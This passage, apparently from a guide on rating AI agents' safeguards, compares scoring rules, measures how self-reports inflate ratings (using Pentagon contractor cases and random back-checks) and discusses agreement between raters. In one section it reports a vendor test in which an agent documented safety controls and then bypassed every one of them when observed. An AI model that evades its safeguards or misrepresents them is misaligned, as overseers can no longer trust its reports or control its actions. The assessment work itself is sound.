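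The gates would have limited the rating less if the developer's agent had never been tested. The basics and safety gates check the rating but not the evidence behind it. An agent with perfect documentation for every capability but no other evidence would score 50 points and pass both gates. The demonstration gate would then limit it to two stripes, a level called "safeguarded as built". The stricter evidence rule planned for the next version closes most of this gap.

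That version also changes the rule for nine newer practices, which currently count only when they raise the total. One is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs. Under the current rule, the refund agent's score couldn't drop because its login could also change bank details. Naik and colleagues will count the most serious of these practices normally.

A scheme can also rely on gates alone. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, ties each level of its ladder for agent products to something that benchmarks must test. The lower levels cover whether the agent can do the task and whether it stays within its supported tasks. The next levels cover whether it protects confidential information, acts at the user's direction and copes with unusual circumstances. The top two cover resistance to attack and consistent behaviour. Because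 the scheme doesn't average scores, the refund agent's fifteen self-reported claims would not raise its rating. However, benchmarks can't easily test the organisation's practices, such as whether a second engineer reviews each change.

### The SANS caps

The SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity staff, published a maturity model for AI security on 11 May 2026. It rates organisations rather than agents, on a five-stage scale from "unaware" to "optimizing". Its three pillars are Protect (securing the organisation's AI systems), Utilize (using AI for security work) and Govern (policy and oversight).

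SANS Institute's *Self-Assessment Tool* (2026) has fifteen questions, five for each pillar, and takes about ten minutes. Respondents score each answer from 0 to 5. If they can describe what they do but "cannot point to a document, policy, or metric", the score should be at most 2. This cap is a good idea because it limits high scores that lack evidence and leaves low scores unchanged. It is supposed to replace reliance on respondents' honesty, but they apply it themselves, so it still depends on that honesty.

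A document is also enough to lift the cap. This is fair for some questions, such as whether the organisation has a current policy on acceptable use of AI, because the policy itself is good evidence. A document is much weaker evidence for the question of how rigorously the organisation tests its AI systems against attack.

If the refund agent's assessor used this rule and the developer had no documents, all fifteen claims would be capped at 2 and the agent would average 2.00. The developer could then write fifteen one-page policies in a day, and the average would return to 4.25 without any change to the agent. A stricter cap would require a record that someone followed the policy.

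Two further rules limit the overall stage. Cochran (2026), in *SANS AI Security Maturity Model eBook*, gives them as follows:

- Under the Governance Floor Rule, the overall stage can't exceed the Govern stage by more than one.
- Under the Minimum Pillar Rule, it can't exceed the lowest pillar by more than one.

The SANS Institute justifies the governance rule by arguing that without policy and oversight, AI use becomes uncontrolled experimentation and protection has no authority behind it. The other rule prevents strong pillars from offsetting a severe weakness in the overall rating.

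The Minimum Pillar Rule makes the Governance Floor Rule redundant, apart from any effects of rounding. The lowest pillar can't be higher than Govern, so an organisation rated no more than one stage above its lowest pillar is also no more than one stage above Govern. Singling out governance may still be useful as advice.

An organisation at 5 for Protect, 5 for Utilize and 2 for Govern has a raw score of 3.95 under the default weights of 35% for Protect, 30% for Utilize and 35% for Govern. The profile for education and research raises Govern's weight to 45%, which lowers the raw score to 3.65. The cap puts the organisation at stage 3 in both cases, so the hard limit matters more than the weights, as it does in AgentStripes.

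The pillar rules respond to imbalance between pillars, not to the quality of the evidence. If the assessor treated the refund agent's four kinds of requirement as pillars, the lowest would be behaviour at 2, and the agent could get no more than 3. That is a better rating than 4.25, but the rules only produce it because the assessor tested behaviour. If the developer had rated itself 5 on behaviour too, all the pillars would be equal and neither rule would have any effect. Cochran reports that practitioners tried the SANS model in field assessments and that a panel reviewed it, but Naik and colleagues found no peer-reviewed validation.

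### Letting the weakest part decide

A stricter rule sets the overall rating equal to that of the lowest-rated part. The ML Test Score, a 2017 checklist that gives half marks for tests run by hand, uses the lowest of its four section scores as the overall score so that a team can't neglect any section.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, extend the minimum rule to missing evidence. Outside assessors interview people involved with an AI system, from managers to end users, and collect material such as code, data and documentation. They then rate 41 subjects, such as data collection, monitoring and guidance for users, on a scale from 1 (lagging) to 4 (industry-leading). Each subject gets a rating for the process that people followed and one for the outcome. The results determine one of four overall ratings:

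| Overall rating | Meaning | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inadequate access to perform the evaluation | The assessor couldn't rate some subject |
| 2 | Adequate access, but the system falls short of baseline expectations | Some subject is lagging |
| 3 | It meets the baseline, without evidence that it meets best practice | The lowest subject is basic |
| 4 | It meets best practice | Every subject is intermediate or better |

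The refund agent would get a 1, because nobody let the assessor see the code, the live settings or the record of changes. A system with known serious faults gets a 2, so a developer never gains by refusing access. That incentive is sensible, but readers could easily take a 1 to mean the worst system, when it means that the assessor couldn't examine the system well enough to know. The label helps prevent this misreading if it always appears with the number.

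The rule is also very sensitive, because a single gap among the 82 ratings is enough for a 1. If each rating had an independent 1% chance of being out of reach, 56% of assessments would end with the lowest rating. An assessor would probably want a shorter list of subjects where a gap is decisive, which is in effect a set of gates.

Self-reports can still affect the maturity rating, because assessors base the process ratings on interviews, though they base the outcome ratings on the material they collect. Interviewing users as well as managers gives some protection, since users have less reason to overstate how good the system is. But if a developer's engineers all describe a careful testing process, assessors could give that process a high rating on the engineers' word.

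Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems. The first tagged business documents at a large private firm, which had already retired it. They interviewed four employees there. The second was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. They interviewed seven people there.

The interviews did reveal problems. The firm had started its project with little evidence that it was technically feasible, partly because managers wanted to show they were doing something with AI. The developers hadn't consulted the intended users enough, and one interviewee described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the model affected people who needed housing, but had no way to find out.

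Six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance also heard a short presentation of the framework and gave their opinions. Most found it comprehensive and expected professionals to be able to use it. Three thought that assessors could make errors through lack of skill or inconsistent judgement. One couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked for submitting to a third-party assessment.

These results about interviews are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about the rating rule. The researchers collected no data on outcomes in either trial, such as the models' performance records or the documents that the teams produced. Their own rule, read strictly, would therefore give both systems the lowest rating. The researchers call their tests exploratory and don't claim that the framework improves AI systems. Part of the funding came from a university centre that PwC sponsors,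 and PwC sells assurance services.

### Reasoning with probabilities instead

Weights, credits, caps and gates all depend on a number or threshold that somebody chose. A Bayesian assessor instead starts by asking how much more likely the evidence is if the agent meets the requirement than if it doesn't.

Take requirement 6, that the payment service rejects unapproved refunds above $200. Write P(met) for the assessor's probability, before seeing any evidence, that the agent meets it. Bayes' theorem gives the probability after a passing report:

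P(met | report) = P(report | met) × P(met) / P(report)

The same formula holds for "not met". Dividing one by the other removes P(report), which is hard to estimate, and leaves a rule about odds:

P(met | report) / P(not met | report) = P(met) / P(not met) × P(report | met) / P(report | not met)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. The assessor multiplies the odds by it, so the further it is from 1, the more the evidence changes the odds.

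These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for refund agents. Suppose developers report a pass in 98% of cases where the requirement is met and in 75% of cases where it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.75 = 1.31, so an assessor who began with even odds would now put the probability that the requirement is met at 57%. Suppose instead that an outside test passes 95% of agents that meet the requirement and 10% of those that don't. Its likelihood ratio is 9.5, which would take the assessor from even odds to 90%.

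Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose 100 of 200 agents meet the requirement. Developers report a pass for 98 of the agents that meet it and 75 of those that don't, so 98 of the 173 reported passes are correct, or 57%. The test passes 95 of the agents that meet the requirement and 10 of those that don't, so 95 of its 105 passes are correct, or 90%.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 50% | Probability, starting from 20% |
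|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reports a pass | 1.31 | 57% | 25% |
| Outside test passes | 9.5 | 90% | 70% |
| Developer reports a failure | 0.08 | 7% | 2% |
| Outside test fails | 0.06 | 5% | 1% |

A reported pass provides little information if the developer almost always reports one. A reported failure from the same developer is nearly as informative as a failed test, because a developer whose agent meets the requirement would report failure only 2% of the time. The calculation therefore counts unfavourable self-reports much more heavily than favourable ones, which a single weight or credit for all self-reports can't do.

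A self-report is weak evidence because of the second rate, the share of developers who report a pass when they shouldn't. If it were 50% instead of 75%, a passing report would move the assessor from even odds to 66%. At 98%, the report would give the assessor no information. The rate probably also rises once customers start choosing products by their maturity level, which could make self-reports even less useful.

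Likelihood ratios also let us compare kinds of evidence. Ratios from independent evidence multiply, so their logarithms add. On this log scale, with these rates, a passing self-report counts for about an eighth as much as a passing test. Other rates would give a different fraction, so this result doesn't justify replacing 0.4 with 0.12. Calibrating a weight would require both rates for each kind of evidence.

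With this method, two assessors with different starting odds reach different answers from the same report, as the last column of the table shows. The result is the probability that the agent meets a requirement, so it doesn't measure how good the safeguard is. The assessor also needs a rule for combining requirements. If the fifteen unchecked requirements were independent and each had a 57% chance of being met, the chance that the agent met all fifteen would be about 1 in 5,000. Even if every one had passed the outside test, the chance would be only 22%. The true figures would be higher because requirements aren't independent, since a careful developer tends to be careful about most things. But a developer who needs to meet every requirement still needs strong evidence for each one, not just good evidence on average.

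For most assessors, the calculation is mainly useful for checking a scheme's other rules. If a scheme lets self-reports raise an agent from level 2 to level 4, an assessor should ask what error rates would justify that.

### Two attestations from one document

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if each new piece of evidence is still informative once the assessor knows the others. Attestations often don't meet this condition.

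Suppose the refund agent's developer obtains a letter from a second firm, which also finds the payment check effective. Both firms read the developer's design document, which describes a payment check that rejects unapproved refunds, but not the code. An assessor who wrongly treats each letter like the outside test above would multiply 9.5 by 9.5 and go from even odds to 99%.

The correct sum for two letters, A and B, uses the chance of the second letter given the first:

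combined ratio = P(A | met) / P(A | not met) × P(B | A, met) / P(B | A, not met)

If both firms approve whenever the document looks convincing, the second will approve whenever the first does, whether or not the payment service works. The second fraction is therefore 1, and the second letter adds no evidence. The first letter is no better as evidence than the document it relied on. If convincing documents are as common as passing self-reports, at 98% for services that work and 75% for those that don't, the two letters together leave the assessor 57% confident that the service works, not 99%.

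The second firm might notice a contradiction in the document that the first one missed, so its approval adds a little evidence about whether the design makes sense, but none about whether the developer built what the document describes. If the second firm had also sent test payments to the live service, those results would count as new evidence.

The same double-counting can happen in any of the other schemes, even without probabilities. In a weighted average, two attestations based on the same record would get twice the weight of one. If a rating is capped until two independent sources support it, an assessor who counted each organization's letter as an independent source could lift the cap wrongly. To avoid this, the assessor can trace each item back to the record it rests on and count each record once. For requirement 6, the ticked questionnaire, the laboratory's letter and the second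 firm's letter all rest on what the developer's engineers wrote about their own payment service, so they count as one.

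## Measuring how much self-reporting inflates a rating

The refund agent's plain average of 4.25 depends on fifteen ratings of 5 that the developer gave itself. If an outside check of the same fifteen requirements gave an average of 4, self-reporting would have added an average of one point to those ratings and 0.75 to the overall rating. This excess is rating inflation. It has several causes, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

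| Cause | How it could happen with the refund agent | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate overstatement | The head of engineering knows that urgent fixes skip the tests, and ticks "yes" anyway | Penalties, and checks that the developer can't predict |
| Honest misjudgement | She believes that only managers can create approvals, but a former contractor's account still can | Having someone else look |
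| Lenient reading of vague criteria | A questionnaire asks whether staff "regularly" match payments to approvals, and they do it twice a year | Writing "weekly" |
| Choosing what to report | The developer rates the web chat and leaves out the phone version | A full list of systems from another source |
| Crediting documents for behaviour | The release policy requires tests, so the developer reports that engineers run them | Records of the tests |

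Even people who know the requirements well can misjudge their own work. The Cyber AB, the non-profit that authorises assessors for the Pentagon's cybersecurity scheme, had to meet the same 110 security requirements as many defence contractors. In its reply to a Pentagon request for comment, the Cyber AB (2026) admits that its own self-assessments "lacked the necessary rigor" that a practice assessment and then a government one provided. It also describes a conflict of interest for IT staff, because reporting a gap to their managers may make their own work look poor. The Cyber AB benefits when companies have to hire outside assessors, but the admission is still embarrassing for an accreditation body.

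The requirements that companies most often miss also suggest causes other than lying. *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)* (Henderson and Spence, 2022) lists the ten that government assessors most often marked "other than satisfied". The first requires encryption validated under a federal standard. A company could encrypt all its data, honestly answer "yes", and fail because its encryption software was never validated. Another requires companies to assess risk "periodically", which can be read leniently. A third requires them to test their response to security incidents, which a company with a detailed response plan may never have done. The list counts unmet requirements rather than false claims, so these explanations are only plausible.

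### Two measures of inflation

To measure inflation, an assessor needs a self-rating *s* and a verified rating *v* for each of *n* requirements:

average inflation = sum of (*s* − *v*) / *n*

The developer's rating and the assessor's rating are comparable only if they use the same wording and scale and cover the same system over the same dates. If the developer rated release 4.1 and the assessor checked release 4.2, the difference between the ratings also includes the effect of whatever changed between releases. Inflation can be negative if a developer rates itself too harshly.

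The false-pass rate is the share of claimed passes that are wrong. If a developer claims to meet ten requirements and a check shows that it meets eight, the rate is 20%. This differs from the 75% in the earlier Bayesian example, which was the share of unmet requirements that developers report as met. A developer that claims to meet every requirement scores 100% on that measure, even if only two of its ten claims are false.

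An assessor should report both inflation and the false-pass rate, because either can look harmless when the other doesn't. A developer that rates itself 5 wherever 4 would be right has an inflation of 1 but may have no false passes. Another developer rates nine requirements accurately but gives itself a 5 instead of a 0 on the tenth, a payment check that doesn't exist. Its inflation is only 0.5 and its false-pass rate is 10%, but its agent can pay out any amount.

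Verified ratings can be wrong too. If an assessor recorded "other than satisfied" only because they lacked information, counting that as a failure overstates inflation. Inflation is understated when the assessor is lenient.

The choice of companies to audit can matter more than any of this. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies overstate their scores by 150 points and the other 900 by 10 points, for an average of 24. Investigators follow up tips and audit 20 companies, 15 of them from the group that overstates by 150. They will find an average inflation of 115 points, nearly five times the true figure, even if every audit is accurate. Their estimate of the false-pass rate will be too high for the same reason.

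*Department of Defense Issues Report Critical of Contractor Cybersecurity Compliance* (Crusius, 2023) describes a real sample of this kind. The Pentagon's inspector general had helped the Justice Department investigate five contractors, and reported on eight common weaknesses. The best of the five contractors had four of these weaknesses, and two had seven. We learn a lot about those five companies, but they were already under investigation, so they may not be typical of contractors in general.

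Auditing the highest self-scores also biases the measured inflation upward. Summit 7's *A Perfect SPRS Score Turned Into a $507K Settlement* (2026), a podcast from a company that sells compliance services, reports that perfect scores attracted checks by the government. A company that gave itself the maximum can't have underrated itself, so any errors an audit of these companies found would be overstatements, even if companies in general erred equally often in both directions.

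### The 84-point gap

The landing page of the Agent Maturity Compass describes its developers' own test, in which an agent built on GPT-4 scored 100 out of 100 on "keyword-based governance tools" and 16 when the Compass observed it. The developers call the 84-point difference "documentation inflation" and report that the agent bypassed every safety control it claimed to have. The page also advertises an "average gap between claimed and real score", but the only test it describes involved one agent.

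One agent can't establish an average gap, because it doesn't show how much the gap varies between agents. The next agent might have a gap of 10 points, or none.

The two scores also come from different instruments. A keyword-based tool rewards an agent's documentation for mentioning the right safeguards, while the Compass has 138 questions about how the agent operates. Write *x* for the score that the Compass's own questions would give if an assessor believed everything the agent claimed. Then the gap has two parts:

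100 − 16 = (100 − *x*) + (*x* − 16)

Only the second part is inflation on matched requirements. If *x* were 95, inflation would be 79 points, and if *x* were 40, it would be 24. The page doesn't report *x*. The observed score may also be low partly because some questions had no evidence, since the gateway can't capture everything a maturity questionnaire covers. The result was also reported by the people who built the tool, and it makes their tool look necessary.

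If the developers described the test correctly, it shows only that a tool that reads documents can give full marks to an agent that ignores its safeguards when it runs. To measure how much self-reporting inflates ratings on average, an outside team could pick fifty agents at random and have their developers answer the 138 questions. The team would then answer the same questions by observing the agents run, and publish all fifty differences in score, including any where the developers rated their agent lower than the team did.

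### What the Pentagon found when it checked

US defence contractors are a much better source of evidence because they have been scoring themselves against a fixed list of security requirements for years. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that about 200,000 companies supply the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War). Those that handle sensitive but unclassified information have to meet the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171, such as using multifactor authentication and reviewing security logs.

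A company that meets all 110 requirements scores 110. Each unmet requirement subtracts one, three or five points, depending on how much damage the gap could do, so the lowest possible score is −203. The Federal Register's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2020) sets out three depths of assessment, each giving a different level of confidence in the score. The contractor carries out the Basic assessment itself, and government staff carry out the other two. For a Medium assessment, they mostly read documents and talk to the contractor. For a High assessment, they also have the contractor demonstrate its safeguards. All three use the same requirements and arithmetic, so a self-score can be compared with a verified score, which is rare for AI ratings.

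The clearest case is MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts. According to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a third-party consultant told the company its score was actually −142. The company didn't correct its entry until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. It admitted these facts when it settled.

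The difference is 246 points on a scale that spans 313. The Record also reports that the company was failing 78% of the requirements, or about 86 of them. Each unmet requirement lowers the score by at least one point, so a company reporting a score of 104 is admitting to six at most. So at least 80 of the roughly 104 claimed passes were false, a rate of about 77%. This assumes that the company's security hadn't become much worse in the eighteen months between the two scores.

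The inflated score probably had several causes. Until the month it reported the 104, the company had no consolidated written plan describing where each of its systems began and ended, so it may not have known what it was rating. It also used an outside email provider without making sure the provider met the security requirements. But after receiving the consultant's figure in July 2022, the company left the old score in place for eleven months, which is hard to explain as honest misjudgement.

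LOGZONE, a contractor in Alabama, had an even larger gap. It gave itself a perfect 110 in October 2021, and government assessors gave it −170 in 2024, according to DefenseScoop. The company agreed to pay $507,144. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* states that the claims are only allegations and that no one has determined liability. More than two years also passed between the two scores.

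These cases show that a self-reported score can be wrong by most of the scale, even when contractors can be penalized for a false score under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. The cases can't show how often this happens, because contractors with accurate scores don't give anyone a reason to sue. The MORSECORP case, for example, began with a whistleblower, who received $851,000 of the settlement.

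In GovCIO Media & Research's *Where the Pentagon’s CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next*, a supporter of outside assessments says that government assessors score contractors "100, 150 points less" than the contractors thought they would get. He was describing a pattern from experience and gave no sample or average. If government assessors choose companies whose scores look suspicious, his range could be right for those companies but far too high for the rest.

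#### The "75 percent"

Another figure's meaning has changed as companies repeated it. In a press release, the consultancy HCRS (2023) wrote that audits had shown that 75% of contractors that "self-attested as meeting all DoD requirements" were wrong. It credited the figure to another company, FutureFeed, rather than to the Pentagon.

README's *Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push*, an article from a news site that a security company owns, cites a similar figure from John Ellis, then director of the Pentagon's assessment centre. Of the 220 contractors that his staff had assessed over three years, three-quarters had failed to implement baseline controls and had to sign an agreement to fix them. This is evidence of poor compliance, but it isn't a false-pass rate, because it is a share of all the contractors assessed. Some of them may have openly reported a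 score of 60, and so had already admitted the gap that the assessors confirmed.

Even if all 220 had claimed full compliance, the 75% figure would be easy to misread, because each company has 110 requirements it could get wrong. If mistakes were independent and companies were wrong about 1.25% of requirements, 75% of companies would have at least one false pass (1 − 0.9875^110 ≈ 0.75). Mistakes tend to cluster in careless companies, so this calculation doesn't estimate the actual error rate. But it shows that the share of companies with an error can be sixty times the share of requirements with an error, and anyone quoting such a figure should say which of the two it is.

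Auditors have checked only a few other contractors. In an audit of how contractors protected sensitive information, the DoD Office of Inspector General selected 26 of 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million, and assessed security controls at nine. The sample wasn't statistical, so it can't be used to estimate a rate for the rest. In a later audit, the office found similar gaps and blamed contracting officers for not verifying whether contractors met the requirements. This lack of verification may also be why good figures on inflation are scarce, since measuring inflation requires comparing claims with the results of checks.

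For AI audits, the scheme is most useful as a model of how to measure inflation, because contractors and government assessors score the same list with the same rules. The gaps between self-reported and assessed scores will probably differ in size for AI. Requirements for AI agents are often vaguer than "use multifactor authentication", which should make lenient readings more common. An AI developer that fills in a voluntary questionnaire may also risk much less by exaggerating than a contractor that bills the Navy.

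### The suspension of outside assessments

The Pentagon had planned to replace many of these self-scores with outside assessments. The second phase of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), due to start on 10 November 2026, would have required more contractors to get a certificate from an authorised assessment firm. The Pentagon suspended that phase on 13 July 2026.

The Department of War's notice, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), attributes the decision to high compliance costs and bureaucracy, which it says were driving innovative companies out of defence work. The memorandum behind the decision also cites "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity", according to SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC* (2026). Neither reason implies that contractors' own scores were accurate. Contractors must still protect the information,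 and the department will enforce this duty through self-assessments and "select government-led assessments".

The cost argument deserves to be taken seriously. GAO cites official 2021 estimates of $4,042 to $117,768 per assessment, depending on the type. Roughly three-quarters of defence suppliers are small businesses. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department had received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments by September, and that over half supported the pause. Most of these came from contractors who would have had to pay for the assessments. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that in October the task force reviewing the programme outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address its problems.

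The Cyber AB argues that self-assessment has already failed and that third-party certification works. It counts about 2,000 contractors that have earned certificates since early 2025. The Cyber AB authorises the firms that sell the assessments, so its position is unsurprising. The certificates show that many companies can pass an outside check, but not how companies that haven't tried would do.

#### Higher scores, less confidence

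A vendor's survey published on 20 August 2026 found that contractors' self-scores had risen while their confidence in them had fallen. CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to defence contractors, commissioned a research firm to survey 302 of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) gives the main results:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
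|---|---|---|
| Average self-score (maximum 110) | +33 | +51 |
| Extremely or very confident that the score is accurate | 89% | 65% |

The higher average could come from better security, more generous scoring or a different mix of respondents. Nobody checked the scores, so the survey can't separate these explanations. An average of 51 does show that many contractors admit to large gaps. They clearly aren't behaving like the students in the Compass landing page's comparison for self-assessment, who mark their own exams and all score 100.

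Lower confidence doesn't measure inflation either. The research firm did its interviews in May, two months before the suspension, when contractors still expected outside assessments to start in November. Some may have lost confidence because they began preparing and discovered how strict the requirements were. In that case, the 65% might be a more honest answer than the previous year's 89%.

MeriTalk reports that 63% of respondents that had already had a third-party assessment said they passed at the first attempt, and 97% had used a managed-service provider or advisory firm to prepare. So more than a third didn't pass the first time, even though nearly all had help. These companies chose to be assessed early and were probably better prepared than most. A sample of volunteers like this one tends to understate inflation, while a sample of companies already under suspicion overstates it.

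The survey also seems to contradict the department's concern about cost, since 53% of respondents called their budgets "just right" and 24% considered them more than enough. But it covered only current contractors, which left out the companies that had already quit because of the expense, and CyberSheath has an interest in finding that compliance is affordable.

### Nursing homes and Australian businesses

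The rating scheme for American nursing homes is a rare example of one that switched from self-reports to records for nearly every home at once. The federal government rates the homes from one to five stars, partly on how many nurses and care staff they have. Until April 2018, the homes reported their own staffing for the two weeks before an inspection, but the government then switched to daily payroll records. *Most Nursing Homes Overstated Staffing for Years* (Jordan Rau, 2018) compared the two methods for more than 14,000 homes. Seven in ten had lower staffing under the new method, and the average decrease was 12%.

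Not all of that 12% is false reporting. Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski (2019), in *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations*, found that homes had more staff around the time of their inspections than afterwards. A home could therefore report its two weeks truthfully and still give a misleading picture of the year. The two figures cover different dates, so their difference reflects both false reports and higher staffing around inspections. It is also a difference in staffing, and a 12% drop may or may not lower a home's star rating.

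The comparison covers almost all homes, so it avoids the problem of auditing only suspects, and its result is far less dramatic than a fall from 104 to −142. Homes keep payroll records to pay people, which makes the records harder to fake than an entry on a form. An AI developer could also benefit from reporting on a flattering period. If the refund agent's developer reports on a quiet fortnight in September, the figures may be correct but of little use for judging how the agent handles the Christmas rush.

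Australia's Responsible AI Index compares what businesses believe about their AI practices with what they report doing. The 2024 edition, commissioned by the government's National AI Centre, surveyed 413 decision-makers. Of these, 78% believed that their organisation used AI safely and responsibly, but by the index's measure this was correct in only 29% of cases. On average, the organisations had adopted 12 of the index's 38 practices.

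If the 29% refers to the businesses that believed they were doing well, the false-pass rate was 71%. But the researchers measured practice by asking the same people about particular steps, without inspecting the businesses, so the gap is between a general impression and more detailed self-reports. The size of the gap also depends on how many practices the index requires before it counts a business as responsible. The respondents had little reason to lie in a survey, so their overconfidence looks more like honest misjudgement.

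An assessor can apply this result with little extra effort by asking specific questions. Nearly every developer would probably say yes to "Do you control refunds responsibly?", but they are less likely to overrate themselves by accident when asked "Who can create an approval record, and when did you last check the list?" The detailed answers may still be inflated, and the assessor has to check them to find out by how much.

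### Estimating inflation with random back-checks

A back-check is a second assessment of a claim that someone has already rated. Checking every claim may cost too much, as the Pentagon's experience suggests, but checking a random sample can measure inflation for much less. The repeat readings of factory pollution in Gujarat were based on the same idea. If officials choose "Select" assessments because a score looks suspicious, those assessments aren't a random sample and can't measure inflation across all ratings in the same way.

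An assessor can run back-checks as follows:

1. Collect all the self-ratings, with a sentence of explanation for each, and don't let the developer change them afterwards.
2. List every claim, including low ratings and anything the developer marked "not applicable".
3. Draw the sample at random, by a method that the developer can't influence, and announce it only after the ratings are in.
4. Have someone who hasn't seen the self-ratings check each claim against the original wording, for the same version and dates.
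5. Record a refusal as undetermined. Calculate the result once as if the requirement had scored 0 and once as if the self-rating were right, and report both.
6. Keep any checks prompted by suspicion out of the average. They are worth doing, but they answer a different question.

Suppose the refund agent's developer agrees to open its records for six of its fifteen claims, and the draw gives these results:

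| Requirement | Self-rating | Verified rating | Difference | What the check found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8. Permission to create approvals | 5 | 5 | 0 | Only current managers have it |
| 9. Gift cards and store credit | 5 | 3 | 2 | The limit covers gift cards, but the developer didn't count store credit as a refund |
| 11. Payment log | 5 | 5 | 0 | It matches the processor's list |
| 12. Tests before release | 5 | 2 | 3 | The policy requires tests, but engineers skipped them for urgent fixes |
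| 15. Weekly matching of payments to approvals | 5 | 4 | 1 | Staff forgot one week in thirteen |
| 18. Yearly attack exercise | 5 | 5 | 0 | The report and the fixes are on file |

The differences add up to 6, so the average inflation is 1.0. Subtracting this from each of the fifteen claims' scores lowers their average from 5 to 4, and the agent's overall rating from 4.25 to (5 × 2 + 15 × 4) / 20 = 3.50.

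Six checks leave a lot of uncertainty. The differences have a variance of 1.6, and the assessor has checked 6 of 15 claims, so the standard error is

√(1.6 / 6 × (1 − 6/15)) = 0.40

With so few checks, a 95% interval extends about 2.57 standard errors either way, from roughly 0 to 2.0. The assessor can raise the lower end to 0.4 without any statistics. The six checks found 6 points of inflation, and the other nine self-ratings can't be too low because they are at the top of the scale, so average inflation across the fifteen is at least 6/15 = 0.4. This puts the overall rating between about 2.7 and 3.95. The interval is only approximate, because the formula assumes a more regular pattern of differences than six ratings can show.

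The false-pass rate is even less certain. Three of the six requirements checked aren't met as written, which gives 50%. At least three of the fifteen claims are therefore false and at least three are true, so the number of false ones must be between 3 and 12. A 95% interval calculated from the sample is also 3 to 12. The six checks found three real problems, but the interval doesn't narrow down how many of the other nine claims are false.

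A random draw also protects the developer from an overstated estimate of inflation. If the assessor had checked only the requirements it suspected (9, 12 and 15), it would have found an average inflation of 2.0 and a false-pass rate of 100%.

An organisation that rates many agents can get much better estimates, because it can spread its checks. Suppose a registry lists several thousand agents, draws 120 of them at random, and checks one randomly chosen requirement for each. The developers had claimed to meet 100 of these requirements and admitted that they didn't meet the other 20. The checks find that 30 of the 100 claims are false and all 20 admissions are true:

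| | Requirement met | Requirement not met |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reported a pass | 70 | 30 |
| Developer reported a failure | 0 | 20 |

The false-pass rate is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 21% to 39%. The registry can also replace the invented rates in the earlier Bayesian calculation with measured ones. Developers reported a pass for all 70 requirements that were met and for 30 (60%) of the 50 that weren't. A reported pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.00 / 0.60 = 1.67, which would raise an assessor's probability that a requirement is met from 50% to about 63%. The registry needed the 20 admissions in the sample to calculate the 60%, so the draw has to include claims that nobody has a reason to doubt.

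The registry shouldn't subtract the average inflation from every self-rating, because that would penalise developers who rated themselves accurately and still leave the most inflated ratings too high. It can use the measured rates to decide how much credit to give a self-report. It should repeat the draw every year, because developers may become more careful once they know that someone might check.

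## Checking that a rating is reproducible and reporting it

Suppose a second assessor rates the refund agent on the same five behaviour requirements, using the records of the same 300 conversations. The first assessor gave each requirement a 2 because the agent behaved well with ordinary customers but badly with determined ones. The second assessor cares more about ordinary customers and gives each requirement a 3. The gate from the earlier comparison of scoring rules holds an agent at 2 unless all five requirements reach 3. The overall rating therefore rises from 2.00 to 4.50, although neither the agent nor the evidence has changed.

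Differences like this can persist even among experts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three raters scored AI responses from 1 to 5 in a mental health safety test. One rater gave 170 responses a 4 for how they handled boundaries, and another gave 163 of those same responses a 2. Carelessness would have produced a more random pattern, so the two raters were probably applying different standards.

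Gaps in the evidence also cause disagreement. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors used the same frozen material to score security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases and differed by more than one point in only one. They disagreed mostly where documentation described a control but the material contained no implementation to inspect, such as an automatic check that blocks a faulty release. Requirement 12 has this problem when the only evidence is the developer's release policy, because one assessor may give the policy some credit and another may give it none. The framework settles ambiguous cases by taking the lower score, which makes the result more consistent but could underrate a developer that does run its tests.

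Assessors may also work from different material. If one reads the payment service's code and another reads only the design document, both may apply the criteria correctly and still give different ratings.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items that two assessors rate the same. This can be misleading when nearly every item gets the same answer. For example, in *RedactionBench* (2026), a test of removing sensitive text from documents, most words in a document are harmless, so someone who marks every word as safe without reading will agree with a careful reader most of the time.

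Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement is how much the ratings would disagree if they were all paired at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means more disagreement than chance would produce. As *Rating Roulette* (2025) explains, alpha works for any number of raters and for ordered scales, and it leaves out missing ratings. On an ordered scale, a disagreement between 0 and 3 counts for more than one between 2 and 3. By convention, an alpha above 0.667 supports tentative conclusions and one above 0.80 supports strong claims, according to *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026).

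Here are two invented cases in which two assessors pass or fail the refund agent on its twenty requirements:

| | Most requirements pass | Half pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both assessors pass it | 17 | 9 |
| Both fail it | 1 | 9 |
| They disagree | 2 | 2 |
| Share of agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 18% | 51% |
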